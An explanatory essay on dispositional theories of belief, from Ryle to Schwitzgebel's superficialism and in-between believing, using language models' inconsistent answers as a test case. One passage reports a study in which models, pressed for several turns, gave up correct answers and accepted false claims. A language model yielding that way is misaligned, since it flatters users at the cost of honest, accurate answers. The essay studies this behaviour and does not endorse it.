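# Belief as a pattern of dispositions, in-between believing, and language models

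## Belief, assertion and disposition, and how a language model answers

In the philosophy of mind, dispositionalism about belief is the theory that to believe something is to be disposed to speak, reason, act and feel in certain ways. Someone who believes the shop is shut will tend to say so when asked, to work out that she must buy milk elsewhere, and to stay at home. Philosophers developed the theory for people, including people whose tendencies conflict, so that "she believes it" and "she does not believe it" both seem wrong. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, raise a similar difficulty because their answers to a question can depend on how the user words it.

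In an invented example, a user asks a model for the atomic number of cobalt, the number of protons in each of its atoms, and the model correctly answers 27. A little later the user asks what place cobalt has in the periodic table. This is the same question, since the table is ordered by atomic number, but the model answers 28. Then the user asks how many neutrons an atom of cobalt-59 contains, and the model correctly answers 32, which is 59 minus 27. Using 28 would have given 31.

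Three answers are too few to determine what the model believes about the atomic number of cobalt. It may believe the number is 27 and have slipped once, it may have changed its mind twice, or it may have no belief about cobalt and produce whatever number suits the wording of the question. The third answer, that cobalt-59 has 32 neutrons, is weaker evidence of a belief in 27 than it looks, because the model may have seen that statement many times in its training text and repeated it without using the atomic number.

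Real systems have come close to this. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel reproduces a reply he got in March 2025 from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet when he asked which element is two places to the right of manganese. The model first answered iron, then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27 but called that iron too, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finally answered cobalt. Newer systems probably do this less. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that incoherence between a model's responses to different framings of a decision is much rarer in the most capable models. So we shouldn't assume that the puzzle applies to every current system, but it still needs an answer wherever the incoherence remains.

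### Propositions, beliefs and assertions

The first two questions about cobalt are worded differently, but the same fact would make an answer to either one right. Philosophers say that the answers concern the same proposition, which is what a sentence expresses. For example, "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition.

To believe a proposition is to take it to be true. In this sense, the word suggests neither doubt nor faith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives as examples the beliefs that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. A person can also hope that a proposition is true or doubt it, but belief is usually thought to differ from these attitudes in its role in action. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside.

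Most of what a person believes is out of mind at any given moment. Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought seldom crosses his mind. When it does, he has the belief *occurrently*. The rest of the time, including when he is asleep, he has it *dispositionally*, and some writers call it a standing belief. Similarly, "Corina runs a six-minute mile" is true of Corina while she sleeps, provided there are conditions in which she would run one. A strict dispositionalist may deny that Harry's passing thought is a belief at all, since on that view the belief is the lasting tendency and the thought is only a sign of it. A language model that nobody is using computes nothing, so if it believes anything between conversations, it does so only dispositionally.

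Assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case. Belief is a state, so a person can believe something without asserting it, or assert it without believing it. A Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges are wrong has good reason not to say so, and a liar asserts what she does not believe. People can also utter a sentence without asserting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* retells the logician Gottlob Frege's argument that someone who says "if it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining. Much of what language models write is also unasserted. For example, a model does not claim that cobalt has atomic number 28 when it writes that as a wrong option in a quiz or as a line for a confused student in a story.

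So far we have treated belief as all or nothing, but confidence comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number between 0 (certain that it is false) and 1 (certain that it is true). The number is usually interpreted through betting. If you think it three times as likely that a restaurant is open as that it is closed, your credence that it is open is 0.75, and you should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if it is open and nothing otherwise. Lotteries pose a problem for defining belief as high credence. Someone who holds one ticket in a huge fair lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still regard the outcome as open, while firmly believing, with a lower credence, that her son is at school. Philosophers disagree about whether belief and credence are two attitudes or one.

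### What a disposition is

A glass on a shelf is fragile even when nothing is happening to it. Its fragility is a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain conditions. The conditions are called the *trigger* (philosophers often write "stimulus condition"), and the response is called the *manifestation*. For the glass, the trigger is a blow and the manifestation is shattering. An object can have a disposition without ever manifesting it.

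This makes dispositions awkward to define. In the 1930s the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed a rule for the word "soluble": if something is put into water, then it is soluble just in case it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble. The obvious repair is the simple conditional analysis, which considers what *would* happen. On this analysis, a thing is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. David Lewis gave the general form in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997): a thing is disposed, at a given time, to respond in some way to a stimulus just in case it would respond in that way if it underwent the stimulus then. He called the analysis "Simple indeed – but false."

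An object can keep a disposition while something prevents it from showing. A glass in thick packing would survive a blow, yet most people would say that it is still fragile and that the packing only protects it. (Packing is one of several kinds of interference that philosophers have catalogued, and which kind a prompt resembles is a separate question.) The usual response is to add the qualification *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal", so that the claim becomes that the glass would break if struck, as long as nothing interferes. Schwitzgebel applies the same qualification to belief. Someone who finds plaid dungarees hideous is disposed to say so if asked, but she might keep quiet in front of a sensitive friend who has just bought a pair, and her silence then does not count against the belief.

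The clause is harmless as long as one can tell what counts as interference without looking at the outcome. If the owner of a glass blames an unnamed interference every time it survives a blow, calling it "fragile" no longer predicts anything. The cobalt case raises the same problem. Someone who thinks the model believes the answer is 27 will want to call the second wording an interference, and needs to explain why a plain question in ordinary English would interfere.

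"Believes", like "fragile", specifies no particular trigger or manifestation. Glasses break when people twist or shake them as well as when people strike them, and a fragile house of cards collapses without breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) contrasts such everyday words with descriptions that specify both, like "disposed to break in response to being struck". "Believes that cobalt has atomic number 27" is an everyday description in this sense, and it covers the answers to many questions that nobody has yet thought of asking.

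Dispositions also come in degrees. A champagne flute is more fragile than a tumbler, and the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman objected that older analyses, which define fragility simply as "would break if struck", leave no room for this comparison. Describing a system that answers 27 ninety-five times out of a hundred also requires degrees.

### How a language model produces an answer

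A language model is a neural network, which here means a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for turning an input text into an output. The output is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To write a reply, the software around the network picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the reply is complete. The developers set the weights in training, gradually adjusting them so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of writing.

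Software usually picks the next token partly by chance, in a step called sampling. Suppose that after the words "The atomic number of cobalt is" the network gives 27 a probability of 0.9 and 28 a probability of 0.06. Software that draws in proportion to these probabilities will write 28 about once in seventeen tries, even with the same model and prompt. Software that always takes the most likely token will write 27 every time. The 0.9 is the probability that 27 comes next in the text, not a credence that cobalt's atomic number is 27. If the text so far is a list of common mistakes in chemistry exams, 28 may well be more likely to come next, for reasons unrelated to doubt about cobalt.

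Chance does not account for all the variation. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding to remove chance, and gave 13 models questions about facts and mathematics in both original and paraphrased form. Automatic filters removed paraphrases whose meaning had changed, and people who checked about 1,250 pairs judged the two questions equivalent in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. Average accuracy typically changed by no more than five percentage points, but a single model gave conflicting results on up to 47 per cent of the sets of paraphrases.

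On SimpleQA, a collection of short factual questions, GPT-3.5's result under the original wording differed from its majority result over the paraphrases on 21.8 per cent of questions. Graders sorted answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted, and GPT-3.5 was right on only 9.1 per cent of questions in the original wording and 6.8 per cent by majority, so at least about 6 of the 21.8 points are switches between a wrong answer and no answer. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Faghih and colleagues take a right answer to at least one paraphrase as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. A dispositionalist could describe the same results as a tendency to give the right answer only under a narrow range of wordings.

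The network receives more than the latest question. A chatbot usually doesn't store the conversation in its weights; the software feeds in the whole exchange so far, called the context, each time. By the third question about cobalt, the context already contains both 27 and 28, so an experimenter who wants to know which one the model relies on should ask in separate conversations. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, measured how much earlier turns can affect a model's answers. They chose questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings, then pressed a false answer on it for up to four turns, starting with a flat contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority. They saved the conversation at the point where the model accepted the false answer.

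Llama 3.2 Instruct 3B, a small model from Meta, gave in to a false claim on 300 of 313 questions. For 46 of these, the researchers asked the question again and told the model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. It answered correctly 16 times with the whole conversation in place and 42 times with a neutral history instead. Similar comparisons for the Qwen and DeepSeek models showed no reliable difference. Unlike Llama, one small DeepSeek model accepted the falsehood on 62 of 67 questions but answered all 62 correctly when the researchers asked again within the same conversation. Acceptance looked much the same in the two models, but they were disposed to answer quite differently when asked again.

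Companies that build products on a model also put their own text, called the system prompt, before the conversation. It may give the model a name or a manner, or forbid certain subjects. Like everything in the context, it affects answers while it is there but does not change the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training on a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that answers questions. Its effects persist in every later conversation, so it is the more natural place to look for a lasting change in what a model is disposed to say.

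Many current models write out reasoning before they reply. This text enters the context as the model produces it, so the model in effect answers a longer question than the user asked. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* tests what difference this makes by letting a model reason for a while, making several branches from that point, and comparing the beliefs elicited independently from each branch. Beliefs, as the paper measured them, shifted meaningfully during the reasoning.

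A language model can use tools by producing a request in a fixed format. Ordinary software carries out the request by searching the web, running a program, changing a file or sending a message, then returns the result as more text. A model with tools can therefore act as if something were true, for instance by typing 27 into a program that somebody will use, but its actions may not match its words. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports experiments in small grid worlds described in text, where some of the agents' failures seemed to come from difficulty turning information into action, even though they had the information they needed.

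Dispositionalism has two main rivals. Representationalists hold that to believe a proposition is to have an internal representation of it, stored in the mind and ready for use in reasoning and choice. Interpretationists hold that to believe it is to behave in a way that an observer can best predict or make sense of by attributing the belief. For the cobalt transcript, a representationalist would want to look inside the network to find out whether it stores 27 and uses it to answer the neutron question. An interpretationist would ask only which attribution, 27 or 28 or neither, best predicts the model's next hundred replies.

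## The theory that belief is a pattern of dispositions

For a dispositionalist, the model's belief about cobalt, if it has one, consists in its tendencies to answer, calculate and act as though the number were 27. It doesn't matter whether the network stores 27 anywhere. The model has these tendencies whether or not anyone is trying to predict its replies. The theory goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who arrived at it by attacking a traditional picture of the mind.

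### Ryle and the thin ice

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) traced that picture to Descartes. On this view, every person has a body, which anyone can observe, and a mind, whose workings only its owner can observe. Words such as "believes" and "hopes" then refer to private episodes that other people can only guess at. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". He pointed out that teachers, magistrates and friends apply these words to other people every day and know how to correct mistakes in using them, which would be hard to explain if the facts were hidden.

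Ryle thought the picture rested on a category mistake, the error of treating a thing as belonging to one kind when it belongs to another. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories, and then asks where the University is. He assumes the University is another institution alongside them, when it is just the way they are organised. On Ryle's view, someone makes a similar mistake if she has learned everything a man says, infers and does about a subject and then asks where his belief is.

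Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* treats "believes", like "brittle", as a word for a disposition. Brittleness and a smoking habit each show themselves in nearly the same way every time, and Ryle called such dispositions single-track. He thought that most words for character and intellect stand for more varied dispositions, which philosophers now call multi-track. His example was the pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*. To show what kind of pride she has, Jane Austen had to show her acting, speaking and feeling in a thousand situations, because no one kind of act amounts to it.

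Believing is multi-track too. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is dangerously thin will say so without hesitating, object when other people deny it, and draw conclusions from it. He will also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. Ryle wrote that these things "hang together on a common propositional hook", because descriptions of the shudder and the warning would both include the words "thin ice". None of them on its own is the belief. A skater may tell everyone that the ice will hold, but if he keeps to the edge and calls his children away from the middle, he shows that he has doubts. Someone can believe that the earth is round without ever repeating the sentence to himself, as long as he infers, imagines and acts accordingly.

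Behaviourism is the view that talk about minds is really talk about behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, readers have usually taken Ryle to be offering a form of it in place of Descartes's theory. His theory is subtler than a crude behaviourism that would identify the skater's belief with some outward response, such as saying "it's thin" when asked. It sets no limit to the ways a belief can show itself, and it concerns what a person would do, so someone who never goes near the pond can still believe that the ice is thin. It also allows for events that nobody else can observe. The shudder is partly a feeling, and Ryle wrote elsewhere of silent conversations and of tunes in a person's head.

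Ryle did not make clear how much weight he meant to give these private events. In 1950 the philosopher Stuart Hampshire complained that Ryle's purpose was ambiguous, because he seemed to want to do without them in some places and to rely on them in others.

### Schwitzgebel's version

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, removed the ambiguity by making conscious experience central. His example is the belief that there is beer in the fridge. The *behavioural* dispositions that go with it are tendencies to speak and act, such as saying that there is beer or offering some to a thirsty guest. The *phenomenal* dispositions are tendencies to have certain experiences, such as feeling surprised to find the fridge empty. The *cognitive* dispositions are tendencies to enter mental states that are not just experiences, for example to conclude that there is beer in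 the house. Some dispositions mix these types, like the tendency to search the shelves anxiously when the beer seems to have run out.

Schwitzgebel calls the whole cluster a stereotype, adapting an idea from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, but a white or three-legged animal can still be a tiger. The stereotype for a belief is the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with it, even if they have never thought about it before. Probably nobody has ever considered what it would be like to believe that Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, but anyone can work out roughly how someone who believed it would behave at the bowling alley.

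On this account, a person believes a proposition if they match the stereotype for believing it "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. Even a feeling of inward assent isn't enough, since people sometimes assent to sentences they don't really understand.

The person ascribing a belief has a good deal of discretion over what counts as "appropriate". In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a child studying for a test learns that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but she isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were refugees, warriors or Native Americans. Someone wondering how she will do in a quiz on dates might well say that she believes it, while someone who wants to know whether she would conclude that Europeans landed there might not. Her state of mind is the same in both cases, but the best description of it depends on the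 purpose. Schwitzgebel also accepts that people's stereotypes differ a little, so in extreme cases one speaker could accurately ascribe a belief where another could not. He thinks this is harmless because both speakers would still agree about the child's dispositions.

He also gives some guidance on when a *ceteris paribus* clause is a fair excuse and when it only explains away awkward behaviour. Joe believes there is beer in his fridge, but he is stingy and tells his guest there is none. The lie doesn't count against the belief, because Joe departs from the stereotype only in a narrow range of circumstances and will match it again once the guest has gone. If Joe instead denied having beer although he understood the question, had no wish to lie and was under no pressure, one would expect him to depart from the stereotype elsewhere too, perhaps by going out to buy beer.

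Schwitzgebel concedes that this comes close to restating what "other things being equal" already meant, so it is not an independent rule. It still has some use, because anyone who excuses Joe's denial commits to a prediction about what Joe will do when the guest leaves, and that prediction may be false.

In his later paper, Schwitzgebel calls his position *superficialism* about belief. A superficialist about some property thinks that whether a thing has it depends entirely on facts at or near the surface. What counts as the surface varies with the property. A superficialist about human beauty might stop at the skin, while a superficialist about cats might include the internal organs, so that an accurate copy of a cat would be a cat whatever its DNA. For belief, Schwitzgebel puts behaviour, experience and cognitive transitions on the surface. He leaves out the state of the brain and the fine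 detail of how the mind processes information, which matter only because they produce the dispositions.

He compares beliefs to personality traits. Something about extraverts' brains makes them seek company and enjoy it. But being an extravert is just being disposed to act, think and feel like one, so a creature with a very different brain but the same dispositions would be just as extraverted.

### The plaid dungarees

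On Schwitzgebel's account, believing that plaid dungarees are hideous means being disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted at the sight of them, and to think less of a friend's taste on seeing her in a pair. If a woman with this belief wears plaid dungarees to meet a suitor she wants to get rid of, this looks like evidence against the belief, because she hasn't refused to wear them.

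If a woman wears plaid dungarees because she wants to look repulsive, that is evidence that she believes they are repulsive. A woman who had the same aim but thought them charming would not wear them. The disposition to wear them in these unusual circumstances therefore helps distinguish the two women, and Schwitzgebel counts it as part of having the belief. Keeping quiet to spare a friend's feelings is also compatible with the belief, but it doesn't distinguish people who have it, since someone who liked dungarees might also have reasons to keep quiet.

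An observer who only counted how often the woman wears plaid would therefore misjudge what she believes. The pattern consists of conditionals that each connect an action with a situation and a purpose. A language model that writes 28 as a wrong option in a chemistry quiz is like the woman in dungarees. If its task is to write a tempting wrong answer, writing 28 fits the belief that the answer is 27.

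Schwitzgebel uses the same example to argue for superficialism. He imagines an alien whose internal workings are as different as possible from a human's. It recoils in horror at an online advertisement for plaid dungarees, says something unflattering in its own language, would buy a pair only as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He thinks most people would find it natural to say that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He also imagines a being with human internal workings that has none of these tendencies and isn't concealing anything, and thinks most people would deny that it has the belief.

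Someone could insist that the alien doesn't believe this but "schmelieves" it, where to schmelieve is to have the right dispositions but the wrong insides. Schwitzgebel replies that people would then need a third word for what believers and schmelievers share, since it would let them predict what each would say, feel and refuse to wear. They would use this word for new acquaintances, whose insides they know nothing about, and would soon use it the way they now use "believe".

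### Whether the analysis goes round in a circle

The woman in the dungarees acted on a desire as well as a belief, and in 1957 the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each made this the basis of an objection to theories like Ryle's. In Chisholm's example, Geronimo believes that his aunt will arrive at the railroad terminal in twenty-five minutes. It doesn't follow that he is disposed to go to the terminal. He will go only if he wants to pick her up, and only if he isn't too confused about how to get there. The argument has four steps:

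- To analyse belief in terms of behaviour, one must say what a believer would do without using words such as "believes" and "wants".
- What a believer would do depends on what else he believes and on what he wants.
- So the analysis has to mention other beliefs and desires, and an analysis of any of those would have to mention still others.
- It therefore never arrives at a description of behaviour alone.

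Schwitzgebel accepts all of this but denies that it is a problem for his theory. Chisholm's argument refutes attempts to replace talk about minds with talk about behaviour. Schwitzgebel is instead asking when it is right to say that a person believes something, and he sees no reason to avoid mentioning her other beliefs and desires in the answer.

Philosophers who do want to get rid of the mental vocabulary can instead define all the mental states together, much as the rules of chess define the pieces. What a rook can do depends on the other pieces, since they block it and it captures them, and the same is true of a bishop, but the rules are not circular, because they fix what all the pieces do at once. In 1972 David Lewis showed how to do this for the mind, using a technique called Ramsification after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. One writes down everything that common sense holds about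 beliefs, desires and other mental states, and then replaces each mental word with a placeholder. The result is roughly that there are states X, Y and Z such that a person in X and Y will refuse to wear plaid dungarees, a person in X and Z will put them on to meet a suitor, and so on. In the later paper Schwitzgebel says that one could ideally remove the terms for cognitive dispositions in this way. Words for conscious experience would remain alongside words for behaviour, so even this wouldn't reduce the mind to behaviour.

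Liberal dispositionalism therefore escapes the charge of circularity, but it no longer explains belief to someone who has no notion of a mind, as some earlier dispositionalists wanted to do. It also has the practical drawback that an observer must work out beliefs and desires together, because an action is evidence of a belief only given assumptions about what the agent wants. This is usually easy with people, because most of us want similar things, but harder with a system whose aims, if it has any, are in doubt.

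### Perfect actors and super-spartans

Putnam argued in 1963 that two beings could behave alike in all circumstances and yet be in different mental states. If he is right, a mental state can't be nothing but a set of behavioural dispositions. He imagined a society of "super-spartans" who feel pain as other people do but don't wince, groan or complain, so they behave almost exactly like people who are in no pain. Conversely, a perfect actor could behave as if he were in agony while feeling nothing.

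Similar cases exist for belief. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are by nature unable to act on them. Another example is a courtier who thinks the king is a fool but never shows it. A behaviourist can account for an ordinary courtier of this kind, because he would speak differently in some circumstances, such as to his wife or after a revolution. The objection works only if there are no such circumstances, so that the courtier would praise the king's wisdom even in private, under torture and with his own money at stake. A purely behavioural theory implies that this courtier believes the king is wise, although he thinks the king is a fool.

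Schwitzgebel's phenomenal dispositions handle these cases. The perfect courtier says to himself that the king is a fool and feels contempt during the speeches, so he fails to match a large part of the stereotype for believing that the king is wise. The super-spartans and weather watchers have the inner dispositions and good excuses for not showing them, since the super-spartans have reasons for holding back and the weather watchers cannot act. In Schwitzgebel's own variations, a creature avoids and condemns plaid dungarees just as someone who believes they are hideous does, but the sight of them secretly delights it or only makes it hear a trumpet. He expects people to be reluctant to say that the creature finds them hideous, and this seems right.

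The reply creates a bigger problem for the theory than the answer to Chisholm does. If experience is central to the stereotype, then a being with no experiences fails to match an important part of it, even if it behaves exactly like a conscious person, as a philosophical zombie does. Schwitzgebel holds that a zombie could be at most a borderline believer, though he notes that intuitions about the case probably differ. He argues that experience belongs in the stereotype because people want to know what their friends inwardly think and feel as well as what they will do. But part of the attraction of Ryle's theory was that it let people find out what others believe, and experience is the part of a mind that is hardest to establish from outside. Superficialism is supposed to rest on readily observed facts, but others cannot readily observe whether a creature has any experiences.

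A theorist who rejects this consequence can leave experience out of the theory, but must then accept that the perfect courtier believes what he says, and that a solid block of balsa wood would have beliefs if it somehow behaved exactly like a believer in all circumstances. Schwitzgebel does not strongly object to defending a purely behavioural theory on practical grounds, and he introduces the separate term belief* for a state like belief that may or may not involve consciousness.

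### Whether a pattern can cause anything

Another objection is that if beliefs are causes, they must be something other than patterns of dispositions. Adding experiences to the list of dispositions does not answer it. When a woman stays at home because she believes that the shop is shut, her belief seems to be a cause. But if her belief is only a pattern of dispositions, one of which is the disposition to stay at home when she thinks a trip would be wasted, then it no more causes her to stay at home than fragility causes a glass to break. "It broke because it was fragile" seems to mean only that it was the sort of glass that breaks.

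Ryle denied that beliefs are causes in this sense. A stone caused the glass to break at ten o'clock. The glass's brittleness explains the break in a different way, since to call a glass brittle is to describe how it responds to stones. Similarly, a man passes his neighbour the salt out of politeness, but hearing his neighbour ask for it caused him to pass it at that moment. His politeness is not an earlier event in his mind that set his arm moving. On this view, the woman's belief explains why she stayed at home in the same way that the man's politeness explains why he passed the salt.

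This works less well for reasoning. Someone who believes that the shop shuts on Sundays, and then realises that today is Sunday, comes to believe that the shop is shut. One belief seems to help produce another, and no outside event, such as a neighbour's remark, triggers the change. The realisation itself could be the trigger, in which case the standing belief would again be only the readiness to respond. But liberal dispositionalists count drawing conclusions among the dispositions that make up a belief, so they still need to explain what makes the transition happen.

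In a note to the 2002 paper, Schwitzgebel suggests a way for beliefs to cause behaviour. Dispositions usually have what philosophers call a categorical basis, an underlying condition that produces the manifestation when the trigger occurs. For a fragile glass, it is the way its molecules are arranged. He is willing to identify believing something with being in the underlying condition, as long as the laws of nature guarantee that the condition and the dispositional profile go together. Beliefs would then cause behaviour in the ordinary way. Given that guarantee, he argues, it is hard to imagine evidence for one that isn't equally evidence for the other.

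The suggestion fits badly with superficialism. The human and the alien who both loathe plaid dungarees have different underlying conditions. If the belief is the underlying condition, it is unclear what belief they share. If the belief is the pattern of dispositions they share, it is unclear whether it causes anything. Schwitzgebel acknowledges a "metaphysical rabbit-hole" here, which also troubles functionalists, who define mental states by their typical causes and effects.

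Representationalists also ask what the underlying condition is. Nobody has found a type of brain state that corresponds to believing that the shop is shut. If the condition is psychological instead, the obvious candidate is a stored representation, and dispositionalists seem to have adopted the rival theory under another name. That conclusion seems too quick, because a disposition may have many scattered causes, as extraversion presumably does. People say that someone accepted an invitation because she is outgoing, without supposing that one item in her head is responsible. But a dispositionalist who answers this way has to admit that "because she believes it" is a looser explanation than it sounds, and moving to the liberal theory does not remove the objection.

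### Whether the theory ignores mechanism

The last objection is that superficialism is unscientific. Schwitzgebel attributes it to the philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, who argue that we should discover what belief is scientifically, as we discovered what water is, by finding whatever best explains how beliefs behave. Psychologists have found many regularities in how people form, use and change their beliefs. The critics say the best explanations of these findings refer to structured representations that people store and retrieve, while a dispositionalist can only restate the findings as further dispositions. They conclude that beliefs are relations to stored representations.

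In a card-sorting experiment that Jerome Bruner and his colleagues published in 1956, people told to make a pile of the spades and clubs worked faster and made fewer mistakes than people told to make a pile of the cards that were neither diamonds nor hearts, although the two piles are the same. Representationalists explain this by saying that people given the negative instruction store it in a form that contains "not" and have to translate each black card into that form before they can act. A dispositionalist may say that believing the negative instruction includes being disposed to sort slowly, but this doesn't explain why they sort slowly.

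In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people spend a long time turning knobs, then paid them either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant that the task was fun. Those paid one dollar later reported liking the task more than those paid twenty. Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance explains this as a clash between beliefs. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie, but the people paid one dollar believed they had lied for nothing, which conflicted with their good opinion of themselves. They relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been enjoyable. This explanation treats beliefs as things that can conflict with and displace one another.

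Carlo Reverberi and colleagues (2012) gave people sentences such as "If there is a 3 then there is an 8" and then showed them a 3 too briefly for them to notice it. They then responded more readily to an 8. The effect didn't run from 8 to 3, though one would expect it to if people had merely come to associate the two numbers. The critics take this as a sign that the mind draws inferences automatically from the form of stored sentences. They also point to the sleeper effect, in which a claim that people at first dismiss because of its bad source becomes more convincing to them over time. It is hard to see why a disposition would get stronger while nothing triggers it.

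These findings support the view that human minds contain structured representations, which Schwitzgebel doesn't need to deny. He offered his account in 2002 as a supplement to representational accounts, which he thinks will serve as well or better for some purposes. He rejects the inference from how humans manage to believe things to what believing is. In the later paper, he says that studying the underlying machinery yields a science of humans or of mammals, and that a general account of belief shouldn't depend on details that aliens or machines might lack. He also thinks a field can be a science without studying underlying mechanisms, since personality psychology studies extraversion without defining it by a mechanism.

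He also argues that the search for stored beliefs raises questions not worth asking. Someone who knows how many planets there are presumably believes that there are fewer than ten, fewer than eleven, and so on, and it isn't plausible that she has stored each of these beliefs separately. Representationalists answer that she has stored a few and works out the rest as needed, and that reaction times can help show which are which. On their view, she should take longer to agree that there are fewer than 127 planets than that there are eight. For a dispositionalist, the difference in speed is interesting but doesn't decide whether she already believed that there are fewer than 127.

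Much of the disagreement is about whether "belief" works like "water" or like "fragile". Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the lakes hold a liquid that nobody there could tell from water but that is a different chemical compound. Many people feel that this liquid isn't water, because being water depends on what a substance is made of. If belief is similar, then discovering stored representations in human believers would reveal what belief is, and the alien in the dungarees example would have only a convincing imitation of it. Fragility, by contrast, doesn't require a particular physical makeup. An icicle and a china cup break easily for different physical reasons, but both are fragile.

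Schwitzgebel's alien and his "schmelief" argument are meant to show that belief, like fragility, is a matter of dispositions. They are persuasive about how people use the word, but his critics think that science may correct ordinary usage here, as it has elsewhere. In 2002 Schwitzgebel was inclined to dismiss the question of what belief *really* is, comparing it to asking whether an ace is really the highest card, whatever game one is playing. In the later paper he says without hedging that a belief consists in dispositions, which leaves him with more to defend.

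Because the theory is neutral about mechanism, it doesn't explain why the dispositions cluster. Ryle's propositional hook identifies what the skater's warnings have in common with his shudders, but not why the same man produces both. A stored representation would explain it, because he would be consulting the same item each time. Dispositionalists have to leave that explanation to psychology, and they treat the clustering as something we observe in people. Schwitzgebel argues that belief is a useful notion because people who have some of the dispositions in a stereotype tend to have many of the others. If most people's dispositions were badly mixed, he thinks, the stereotypes would have little purpose. Nothing in the theory guarantees that the dispositions will cluster in the same way in a system that isn't human.

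## In-between believing

In people, the dispositions that make up a belief usually go together, but sometimes a person has some of them and lacks others. In *In-Between Believing* (2001), Schwitzgebel pointed out that it can be inaccurate to say that a person believes something and also inaccurate to say that she doesn't. He called this an in-between state of belief and argued that it is common. On his 2002 theory, a person in such a state matches the stereotype for believing the proposition in some important respects but not in others.

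Two people can be in between believing and not believing the same proposition even though each has dispositions typical of belief that the other lacks. "In between" therefore does not name a third attitude with dispositions of its own.

### The forgotten surname and the occasional believer

When Schwitzgebel was a first-year student, a man called Konstantin lived across the hall. Rowbottom (2007) retells the case in *«In-Between Believing» and Degrees of Belief*: Schwitzgebel knew Konstantin's surname well at the time (suppose it was Orlov), and by the age of eighty he will have forgotten Konstantin altogether. Moore and Botterill (2023) describe a version of the years between in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*. After twenty years he can recall the name only with effort, but he can pick it out of a list and perhaps correct someone who gets it nearly right. After another twenty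 he can no longer correct the mistake, though a list or a reminder of a vivid incident may still bring the name back. Does he believe, in those middle decades, that the man's surname was Orlov?

Another of Schwitzgebel's characters, Antonio, feels sure during church services that a divine force guides the world, and he feels certain that God is involved when a child is born or a friend dies. At other times he just as sincerely regards religion as metaphorical, and he doesn't defend it in debates.

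In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel extends the notion of in-between believing to people whose actions conflict with their sincere assertions. Neither of the earlier cases depends on such a conflict.

### What in-between believing is not

Middling credence is the state most easily confused with in-between believing. A voter whose credence that her candidate will win is 0.6 says "probably" to friends and opponents alike, and wherever she is she would want decent odds before betting much on the result. Antonio says "certainly" in one place and "no" in another, and may never say "probably". Averaging his answers would give a middling number, but that number wouldn't predict any of them.

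Schwitzgebel counts low confidence as one way of falling short of a stereotype, because someone with a credence of 0.75 hesitates more and is less surprised to be wrong. He thinks calling a person with a credence of 0.55 a believer is like calling a colour yellow when it is 55 per cent yellow and the rest blue and red. But many in-between cases don't involve a steady middling confidence. Someone halfway through forgetting a telephone number, for example, may be very confident of it or have no idea, depending on what prompts them to recall it.

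A juror who has heard both sides and concluded that the evidence doesn't settle the matter has suspended judgement. In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh argues that suspending judgement involves a belief, roughly the belief that one can't yet tell whether the proposition is true. The juror fully has that belief. She says she can't tell, inside and outside the courtroom, and she wants more evidence. Antonio, by contrast, would say in church that he can tell.

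But the two states can overlap. In a guest post on a philosophy blog, Schwitzgebel considers a sceptic who suspends judgement about whether a carriage is coming but still acts skilfully in response to it. He suggests that she may have suspended enough of the dispositions that make up the belief, including any conscious judgement that the carriage is coming, to be in between believing and not believing it.

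In-between believing also differs from ignorance. A stranger who never met Konstantin would pick his surname from a list of four about one time in four, and Orlov would look no more familiar to her than the others. Schwitzgebel in his forties would usually choose correctly and recognise the name. In-between believing is also more than ignorance on the observer's part. A few more questions would probably settle whether a quiet dinner guest believes in God, but more questions to Antonio would only produce more mixed answers. Schwitzgebel holds that we could know everything about such a person and still be unable to classify him as believing or not believing.

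Antonio's case differs from a change of belief over time because he has both tendencies at once. Even while he is mending a bicycle and not thinking about religion, he would feel sure if he were in a church and would not speak up for God in a debate. If a woman who lost her faith in June returns to her old church in July, the service does not restore her belief, whereas Antonio is sure again as soon as he goes back.

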